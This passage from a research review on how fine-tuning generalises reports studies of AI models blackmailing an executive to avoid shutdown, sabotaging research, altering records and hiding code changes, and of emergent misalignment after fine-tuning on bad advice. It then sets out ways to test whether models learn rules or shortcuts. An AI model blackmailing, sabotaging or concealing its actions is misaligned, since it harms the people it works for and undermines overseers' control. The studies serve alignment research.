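Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution before any examples of conduct. They trained a base model on invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. These figures cover blackmail alone, in a model with only light chat training, so they are not comparable with the table. In a similar experiment, the documents' benefit persisted through later RL.

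The proposed explanation is that a model falls back on its pretraining where its safety training has gaps. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats and included almost no cases in which the model could use tools. On this account, when the model was given a dramatic office scenario about an AI, it continued the story the way science fiction often does. Training on the new documents then changed how it predicted an AI would act.

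One of their tests supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so the model's good conduct after the earlier training depended partly on a surface cue. The newer training has not entirely removed this dependence. Claude Opus 4.5 still answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

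Other evidence on how far good conduct spreads is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the first remedy generalised poorly and the better ones took many attempts to find. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published simulated deployments in which some AI agents still altered records or hid a code change.

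Training aimed directly at a test can generalize further than it did for Kutasov and colleagues. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted one failure that researchers could already measure well, which is an easier goal than instilling good character in general.

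### Bad examples that spread widely

A few thousand bad examples can change a model's conduct far more than those first 10,000 good ones did. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with Python code that contained security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model trained this way will praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues got such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

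*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and did not arise from secure code or from insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching version is the most informative control because it keeps nearly the same code but changes its apparent purpose, so the model seems to have responded to the purpose. However, this result did not hold in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, 1.8% to 5.2% of responses were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

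Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment does not require training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect advice in any area led to broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

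They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training, and found a feature that they interpret as a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples undid the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This quick reversal fits the selection view, particularly the account of a model as a mixture of policies. On this reading, the bad examples gave more weight to a character the model had learned in pretraining.

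A switch of character should affect all questions about equally, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect is uneven and partly predictable. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation that prompt *x* produces in the model before the harmful fine-tuning, and *μ* the average activation over the training prompts. They measured the distance

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

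for 822 prompts, then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve pairings of model and data set. The figure flatters the method somewhat, because they averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. But the models showed almost no such correlation before the harmful training, and models that had merely received an instruction to be evil showed no consistent one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise predicted how a model would answer particular questions after harmful fine-tuning from its activations beforehand.

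The format of the examples matters as well. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote conversations as code with the same content, so that a question about blood donation became a request for a function that decides who may donate. Misalignment was 52.5% less common on average with the code format than with the advice format. If the model had simply inferred from the bad advice that it should do harm, the format should have mattered much less.

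Fine-tuning on harmless content can also produce emergent misalignment. One data set that does this consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. No moral principle connects this taste with recommending crimes, although both might belong to the kind of character a model associates with odd answers.

### Why removing bad examples often fails

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal report from June 2026, examines why finding and deleting bad training examples often works poorly. It covers three traits of Gemini models after SFT: they express distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, they doubt that the year is really 2026, and they blackmail people in a version of Anthropic's scenario.

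To find the source of the traits, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, a model that does not show these traits. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the prompts several times, changing only the teacher model that wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model doubted the date and committed blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Distress depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

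The report lists seven possible reasons why a trait survives filtering. The last column gives the evidence for date confusion and blackmail.

| Hypothesis | How the trait would survive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Milder examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the model extends them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers pass on a teacher's traits to a student with the same initial weights | Unlikely, since teacher and student had different initial weights |
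| Persona from pretraining | The data identify the model as Gemini, and it adopts what it had already learned about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits respond differently |
| Persona from post-training | The remaining answers still fit an assistant with the trait | Still possible |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause, since new answers to the same prompts removed the traits |
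| Misleading prompts | The selection of prompts causes the trait even when the answers are good | Not the main cause, for the same reason |
| Fixed in pretraining | No SFT data could remove the trait | Ruled out, since Olmo's answers removed it |

The researchers then changed the teacher for only part of the data. To study date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts on which at least one teacher's answer mentioned a date. The student doubted the date when Gemini wrote the answers to these prompts and Olmo's teachers wrote the rest, but not when the teachers were swapped. However, deleting the same prompts from the data written by Gemini had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were the same with 540 prompts whose answers involved role play.

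A likely reason is that an answer from another teacher shows the student a different way to respond, while after a deletion the student still learns from the similar answers that remain. The first experiment by Kutasov and colleagues fits this explanation, since they also filtered out every transcript with the wrong action and made little progress until they changed how the remaining answers were written.

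The evidence is firmer for date confusion than for blackmail. Almost every change to the mixture affected blackmail, including using Gemini's answers on only 89 prompts about harmful requests, so role play is not its only source. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays along with a story. If so, a filter that looks for blackmail would miss the examples that cause it, because those examples need not show anyone doing anything wrong.

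### Which cases a principle covers

Wide generalisation therefore does not show that a model has learned the intended principle. Two clear examples are models that suggest bank robbery after training on bad car advice and models that comply with more harmful requests after training on mathematics. As with logic, showing that a model has learned the principle requires both edits that should change its behaviour and edits that should not.

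The second finding is harder to establish for conduct than for logic, because no formal test determines which cases an ethical principle covers, as a truth table or proof checker does for whether a conclusion follows. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the executive who plans the shutdown is having an affair. After training on the advice data, the model considered telling the company's leaders about the affair but rejected the idea as gossip with no bearing on the decision. If the affair were with a supplier whose contract the executive controlled, reporting it might be right. Examples of refusing to blackmail people do not show when an affair should be reported.

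Several principles can fit the same examples, and a model's earlier training can determine which one it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a statement of intended values, then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on the same examples but different documents could end up with different values. Both had generalised from the examples, so either result would be wrong only if it differed from what the developer intended.

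The scores also depend on judgement. Wang and colleagues did not count a wish for more power as misaligned, because it is neither malicious nor illegal, but another team might. GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings of the same answers. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with the model that Anthropic used to score answers in RL, the results were even worse than with their first filter. They attribute this to that model being poor at identifying the right behaviour in such scenarios. Some cases are still clear enough to test without a formal standard. Almost everyone would agree that giving an AI a different name does not make sabotage acceptable, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed that test.

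## How to test which of the two a model has learned

Changing an AI's name works as a test because it alters one feature that should not matter and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. Researchers can test reasoning the same way, with the advantage that logic determines which features matter. The procedure below starts before training because researchers must keep some of the most useful test problems out of the training set.

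### Name the rule and its rivals

Researchers should first write down the rule, precisely enough for a program to compute the right answers, and then list every simpler way of getting the training answers right. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They named three shortcuts: accepting any conclusion made of words from the premise, any that is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and any that is a complete phrase or clause in it. They built a test set, HANS, with many examples on which these shortcuts fail. Models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, did very poorly on it.

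A simple classifier can find cues that researchers haven't thought of. They train it on too little of each problem to determine the answer and see whether it beats guessing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) trained one on single words and word pairs from only the second sentence of each MNLI pair. It chose the right one of three answers 54.3% of the time. Words such as "not" and "never" reveal many answers, because the people who wrote the pairs often used them to make a contradiction. For syllogisms, one could train the classifier on the conclusion alone or on just the number of premises. The method only finds cues that are simple enough for the classifier to learn.

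### Hold out combinations, forms and lengths

A random split leaves test problems that closely resemble the training problems. A better test holds out whole groups of problems: those that combine two particular rules, those that use a logical form such as the contrapositive, and both the longest and the shortest. The short problems matter because some models trained on long syllogisms failed on shorter ones. Each component of the held-out problems must still appear separately in training, or a failure may only mean that the model never learned that component.

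The solutions to test problems should get longer in small steps. Yang and colleagues trained a small transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing out the steps, using solutions of up to 595 tokens. On new problems with solutions in the upper half of that range, its accuracy was 99.6%. Accuracy fell to 79.0% on solutions up to 25% longer than the limit, and to 24.5% on those 25% to 50% longer. This sharp drop suggests that the model depended on something that changes at the edge of the training range, but, as Yang and colleagues point out, it does not show what that was.

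### Build conflict items and equivalent pairs

Conflict items, on which the rule and the shortcut give different answers, can show which of the two a model has learned. Suppose the rule is syllogistic logic and the suspected shortcut is chaining, or saying "yes" whenever the premises lead from the first term of the conclusion to the last. A rival shortcut is to say "yes" whenever the second premise begins with "all".

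| Item | Premises | Proposed conclusion | Logic | Chaining | "All" in second premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All a are b; all b are c | All a are c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | All a are b; some b are c | Some a are c | No | Yes | No |
| C | Some a are b; all b are c | Some c are a | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | All b are c; some a are b | Some a are c | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | Some b are c; all a are b | Some a are c | No | Yes | Yes |

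A model that relies on chaining gets item B wrong, but a model that always answers "no" gets it right. Both models get item C wrong, because the logically correct answer is "yes" and chaining leads to "no". A model that relies on the word "all" gets A, B and C right, so the test also needs D and E.

Researchers should record which wrong answers the model gives. Yang and colleagues built six versions of their arithmetic task, each with a planted shortcut, a feature of the written steps that agreed with the answer throughout training. In one version, for example, an intermediate value always equalled the final answer. The model scored at least 99.7% on familiar problems in all six. When the shortcut no longer agreed with the answer, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and 69.7% to 99.3% of the model's answers matched the shortcut. In one version, accuracy was 1.0% and 79.7% of answers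 matched the shortcut, so at least 19% must have come from some other mistake, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Each problem should also have an equivalent partner with new names, a different order of premises or another form of the same rule, and a model should get credit only if it answers both correctly. *PragMatch* (2026) applies this kind of joint score to models that judge whether a caption is sarcastic about an image. It removes a telltale cue from sarcastic captions, adds one to captions that just don't match their image, and requires correct answers in both conditions. Adding the cue lowered one model's accuracy on the mismatched captions from 99.3% to between 76.1% and 88.3%, depending on the type of cue.

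### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose a cue gives the right answer on 90% of the problems in a test set, and the model always gets those right. On the other 10%, it follows the rule with probability *r* and the cue otherwise. Its accuracy is then

$$A = 0.9 + 0.1r$$

A model that uses only the cue scores 90%, and one that always follows the rule scores 100%. Even a model that scores 95% is right on only half the conflict items (*r* = 0.5).

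A test set made up entirely of conflict items measures *r* directly. If the model gets a share *r̂* of *n* items right, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 100 of 200 conflict items right, its accuracy is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 7 points. An ordinary test set would need about 2,000 problems to contain 200 conflict items. The formula for the interval is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If the model got all 200 right, the formula would give an interval of zero width, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

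Inferring *r* = 0.5 from 95% accuracy assumes that the model makes no random errors. If random errors spoil 3% of its answers, 95% accuracy means that *r* is about 0.79. If they spoil 5%, a model that always follows the rule (*r* = 1) would score 95%. A score of 95% therefore fits any value of *r* from 0.5 to 1, and researchers need the conflict items to find out which value is right.

The calculation also assumes that there is only one cue and that conflict items are no harder than other problems. The confidence interval assumes that the items are independent, but 200 copies of item B with different letters may provide little more information than a single copy.

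Finally, *r* is an average, so it can hide differences between logical forms. Asking each question several times and separating the results by form would show whether the model follows the rule on some forms and the cue on others, or switches unpredictably between the two.

### Compare with the base model and repeat the training

Researchers should give the base model every test they give the fine-tuned one. If the base model already passes the conflict items, SFT did not teach it the rule. But a base model may fail only because it doesn't answer in the required format, so researchers should also test it with a few solved examples in the prompt. They can also fine-tune a copy of the base model on unrelated problems with the same answer format to measure how much of the improvement comes from the format alone.

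The test should be run on several fine-tuned copies of the model, because the result can depend on the seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary problems. On conflict items that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer, so the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A researcher who trained only one copy could have concluded that BERT never learns the difference or that it usually does.

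Much larger models can vary too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got average scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had measured. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, detecting a true difference Δ between two methods takes about

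$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method, for a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With their estimate of 4.4 points for *σ*, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method and one of 3.2 points takes 40. An estimate from three runs is rough, but few studies of SFT come anywhere near these numbers.

The same model can score differently each time it takes a test because its answers are sampled randomly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated evaluations of nine models 20 times and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on competition tests with only 30 or 40 questions.

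The pretraining seed can matter more than the fine-tuning seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks differed only in their initial weights and data order. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

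Accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Median accuracy on familiar problems was 89%, but a network's accuracy on them was a poor predictor of whether it would generalise. Pretraining a large model 278 times is impractical, but researchers can repeat an experiment on several base models and should be cautious about applying a result from one base model to others.

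### Check the written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers should check the steps as well as the answer, preferably with a program. A right answer can follow an invalid step, as in the cubic equation that a model solved after expanding it incorrectly. Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the steps by changing an intermediate conclusion and letting the model continue from there. If the model still gives the old answer, it probably didn't use that conclusion to reach it. Activation patching is a similar test that changes the model's internal activations instead of its written steps and checks whether the output changes.

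### Measuring how far learning carries

Most studies divide test problems into familiar and unfamiliar ones. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures transfer at several distances from each training problem. The researchers tested models on 64 competitive programming problems (level D0) and on variants at four increasing distances from them (D1 to D4).

In one D0 problem, a girl has to cross a two-row maze in which cells turn to lava and back. In the D2 version, a maintenance trolley travels on two parallel railway lines with segments that close and reopen. Only the story differs, so the same program solves both. GPT-5.2 wrote the D2 stories, and Gemini 3 Pro checked each problem by solving it without seeing the original.

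Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate how much a model learns from how well that learning transfers. A model that solves more of its training problems has more to transfer, so comparing finished models would confuse the two. They therefore saved checkpoints throughout training and compared SFT and RL checkpoints that solved about the same share of D0, which they call matched memorisation. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when both solved about 60% of D0. The last column shows results for the original model with one solved training problem in its prompt, using the related problem where there was one.

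| Level | Relation to the training problem | Before training | SFT | RL | Example in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Same problem | 26% | 61% | 60% | 65% |
| D1 | Same problem, but in C++ instead of Python | 24% | 41% | 54% | 57% |
| D2 | Same task with a new story | 29% | 31% | 38% | 63% |
| D3 | Different problem from the same family of algorithms | 24% | 19% | 33% | 17% |
| D4 | Unrelated programming problem | 22% | 22% | 35% | 10% |

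SFT raised accuracy by 35 points on the training problems but by only 2 points on the same problems retold with new stories. The model had evidently learned to link the wording of each problem to its solution. The errors support this. On the training problems, SFT reduced failures from choosing the wrong algorithm from 116 to 62. On the retold problems, it reduced them only from 177 to 172, while RL reduced them to 125. The example in the prompt worked almost as well when its story was changed, but it hurt performance when it came from a different problem.

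The SFT in this experiment strongly encouraged memorising. The training set had 64 problems and each step used 64 examples, so every step was a full pass through the data, and training could last 1,000 steps. The solutions also came from outside the model. When Zhang and colleagues instead used correct solutions that the model had written itself, SFT transferred better to D2, D3 and D4.

RL's lead on the most distant problems is also uncertain. It disappeared when the training set grew to 256 problems and when a different model was used, although RL kept its lead on the nearer levels. With only 64 problems per level, differences of a few points mean little. "Memorisation" is also a loose term for D0 accuracy after RL, since RL never gives the model a reference solution. The scores depend only on whether the program works, so they do not measure whether the reasoning before it was sound.

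### What common test problems leave out

Qi and colleagues criticise the problems used to test systematic generalisation. In many tests, the parts of a problem hardly affect one another. For example, "jump twice" simply means two jumps. Many tests make problems new only by making them longer. Many also state the required actions in the input, so the model only has to carry them out.

Their grid puzzles, in which the network has to find the moves itself, avoid all three simplifications. Each move shifts or swaps whole rows or columns, or turns a block of four digits, so one move can undo or hide the effect of another. The harder puzzles use twelve combinations of three to five moves that almost cancel out, leaving only a few digits in new places. Every network solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles with two such combinations, although only 10.8% of these puzzles were longer than those in training.

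Qi and colleagues then put two of the simplifications back, one at a time. When the moves acted on separate parts of the grid, the largest network's score rose from 55.3% to 78.4%, close to its score on ordinary held-out puzzles. When the network was given every move except the last, it solved 65.3%, still well below its ordinary score, though it almost reached that score when allowed eight candidate answers. Qi and colleagues conclude that either simplification makes the puzzles about as easy as an ordinary test, but their results support this more clearly for separating the moves than for giving the network all but the last one.

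Some proposed tests require three kinds of reasoning together: working out what each move does, learning how moves interact, and inferring which moves lead to the target. This is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning, but it makes failures harder to interpret. A model may have learned the effect of every move and still fail to find the right sequence, just as someone can know the rules of chess and miss a checkmate. To find out whether a model has learned a rule, researchers also need an easier test that only requires applying the rule.

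### How a test can mislead

The pretraining data may contain problems with the same content as the test problems but different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for such duplicates and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

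Such duplicates can also raise scores on problems that have no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of stories that take several steps of reasoning to solve. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half left out. On a separate set of detective stories, it stayed between 28% and 30%. They recommend also testing on a related benchmark where the model clearly beats guessing. The model did not clearly do so on their own detective stories, where guessing would give about 24%.

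Newly written problems offer better protection. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 316 sentence pairs, using Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026 for the first sentence of each pair. Some pairs imitated the style of MNLI, and the rest avoided its best-known cues. They tested eight language models without fine-tuning them for the task. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the others. They also tested seven of the models with only nouns and verbs left, which removes words such as "not". These models kept less of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%).

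The models could not have memorised these pairs, so the cues probably explain the difference. However, the two sets also differed in other ways, such as sentence length. All eight models were right on at least 93% of the intact pairs without cues, so a model that can draw an inference may still use a shortcut when one is available.

A scoring program can mark correct answers wrong. If it compares each answer with a single reference, it will reject valid alternatives, such as proofs with unnecessary premises. Qi and colleagues avoided this by carrying out each sequence of moves and accepting any that produced the target grid. A program can also read the wrong part of an answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes prompts with several solved examples, where the models often answered the examples again before reaching the real question.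 A program that read only the first line therefore scored the answer to the first example.

A model's output habits can make it look as if it hasn't learned a rule. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 17.6% of the SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after RL. These failures probably come from the habit of writing Python, and are weak evidence of whether the model knew the algorithm. In the Greek study, changing the seed lowered one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not change its accuracy on the other statements. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown". An average score would make this look like a general loss of logical ability, so researchers should report accuracy separately for each type of correct answer.

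If a model scores each possible answer, researchers can remove its constant preference for particular answers by subtracting each answer's average score over all the problems. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI problems with the nouns removed. It seemed to keep only 22% of its above-chance accuracy before this correction, but 49% after it.

Testing a checkpoint too early can mislead, because some effects take time to appear and accuracy may dip before it recovers, as it did when Ren and colleagues trained on long mathematics solutions. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed duplicates into Olmo 3's fine-tuning data at a realistic rate, the duplicates made no difference on unseen problems after five passes. After ten, the model trained with duplicates led by 11.4 points. Part of that lead arose because the accuracy of the model trained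 without them fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, a decline that a single late checkpoint would not have shown.

The hardest error to rule out is a second shortcut that also passes the controls, as the "all" cue would if the test had only items A, B and C. No finite test can rule out every shortcut, but a shortcut has to be more complicated to pass each new kind of conflict item, which makes it a less likely explanation for the model's success.

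### Rule, shortcut or undecided

A verdict should rest on several tests, because each of them has an innocent explanation for failure and a suspicious one for success.

| Test | Evidence for a rule | Evidence for a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict items | About as accurate as on ordinary problems of equal difficulty, for every suspected cue | Much less accurate, with most wrong answers matching one cue |
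| Equivalent pairs | Answers differ no more than when the same question is repeated | Answers change when the cue changes |
| New combinations and forms | Little or no loss if the model knows the parts | Large loss even though the model knows the parts |
| New lengths | Gradual decline on longer problems that slips can explain, and no decline on shorter ones | Sudden drop just outside the training range, in either direction |
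| Written steps | Valid, and the answer changes when a step does | Invalid, or the answer stays the same whatever the steps |

The conclusion that a model has learned a rule is justified if the left-hand pattern holds across all the tests and in nearly all training runs. Concluding that it uses a shortcut takes less evidence. If its errors on conflict items follow a known cue and it can solve equally hard problems without that conflict, it relies on the cue at least some of the time. Failure on new lengths alone doesn't establish a shortcut, since the model may have made slips or run out of space.

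The verdict should be "undecided" if training runs disagree, if the confidence interval is too wide, or if the errors match no known cue. In the worked example, the interval from 43% to 57% rules out both that the model always follows the rule and that it always follows the cue. If breaking the results down by logical form separates the successes from the failures, each form should get its own verdict. Otherwise the verdict should stay "undecided".

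None of these conclusions shows what SFT contributed. Even if the base model fails every test that the fine-tuned model passes, SFT may only have brought out an ability that the base model already had but the prompts did not elicit. To check this, researchers could give the base model more varied prompts and measure how many training examples it needs before it passes.
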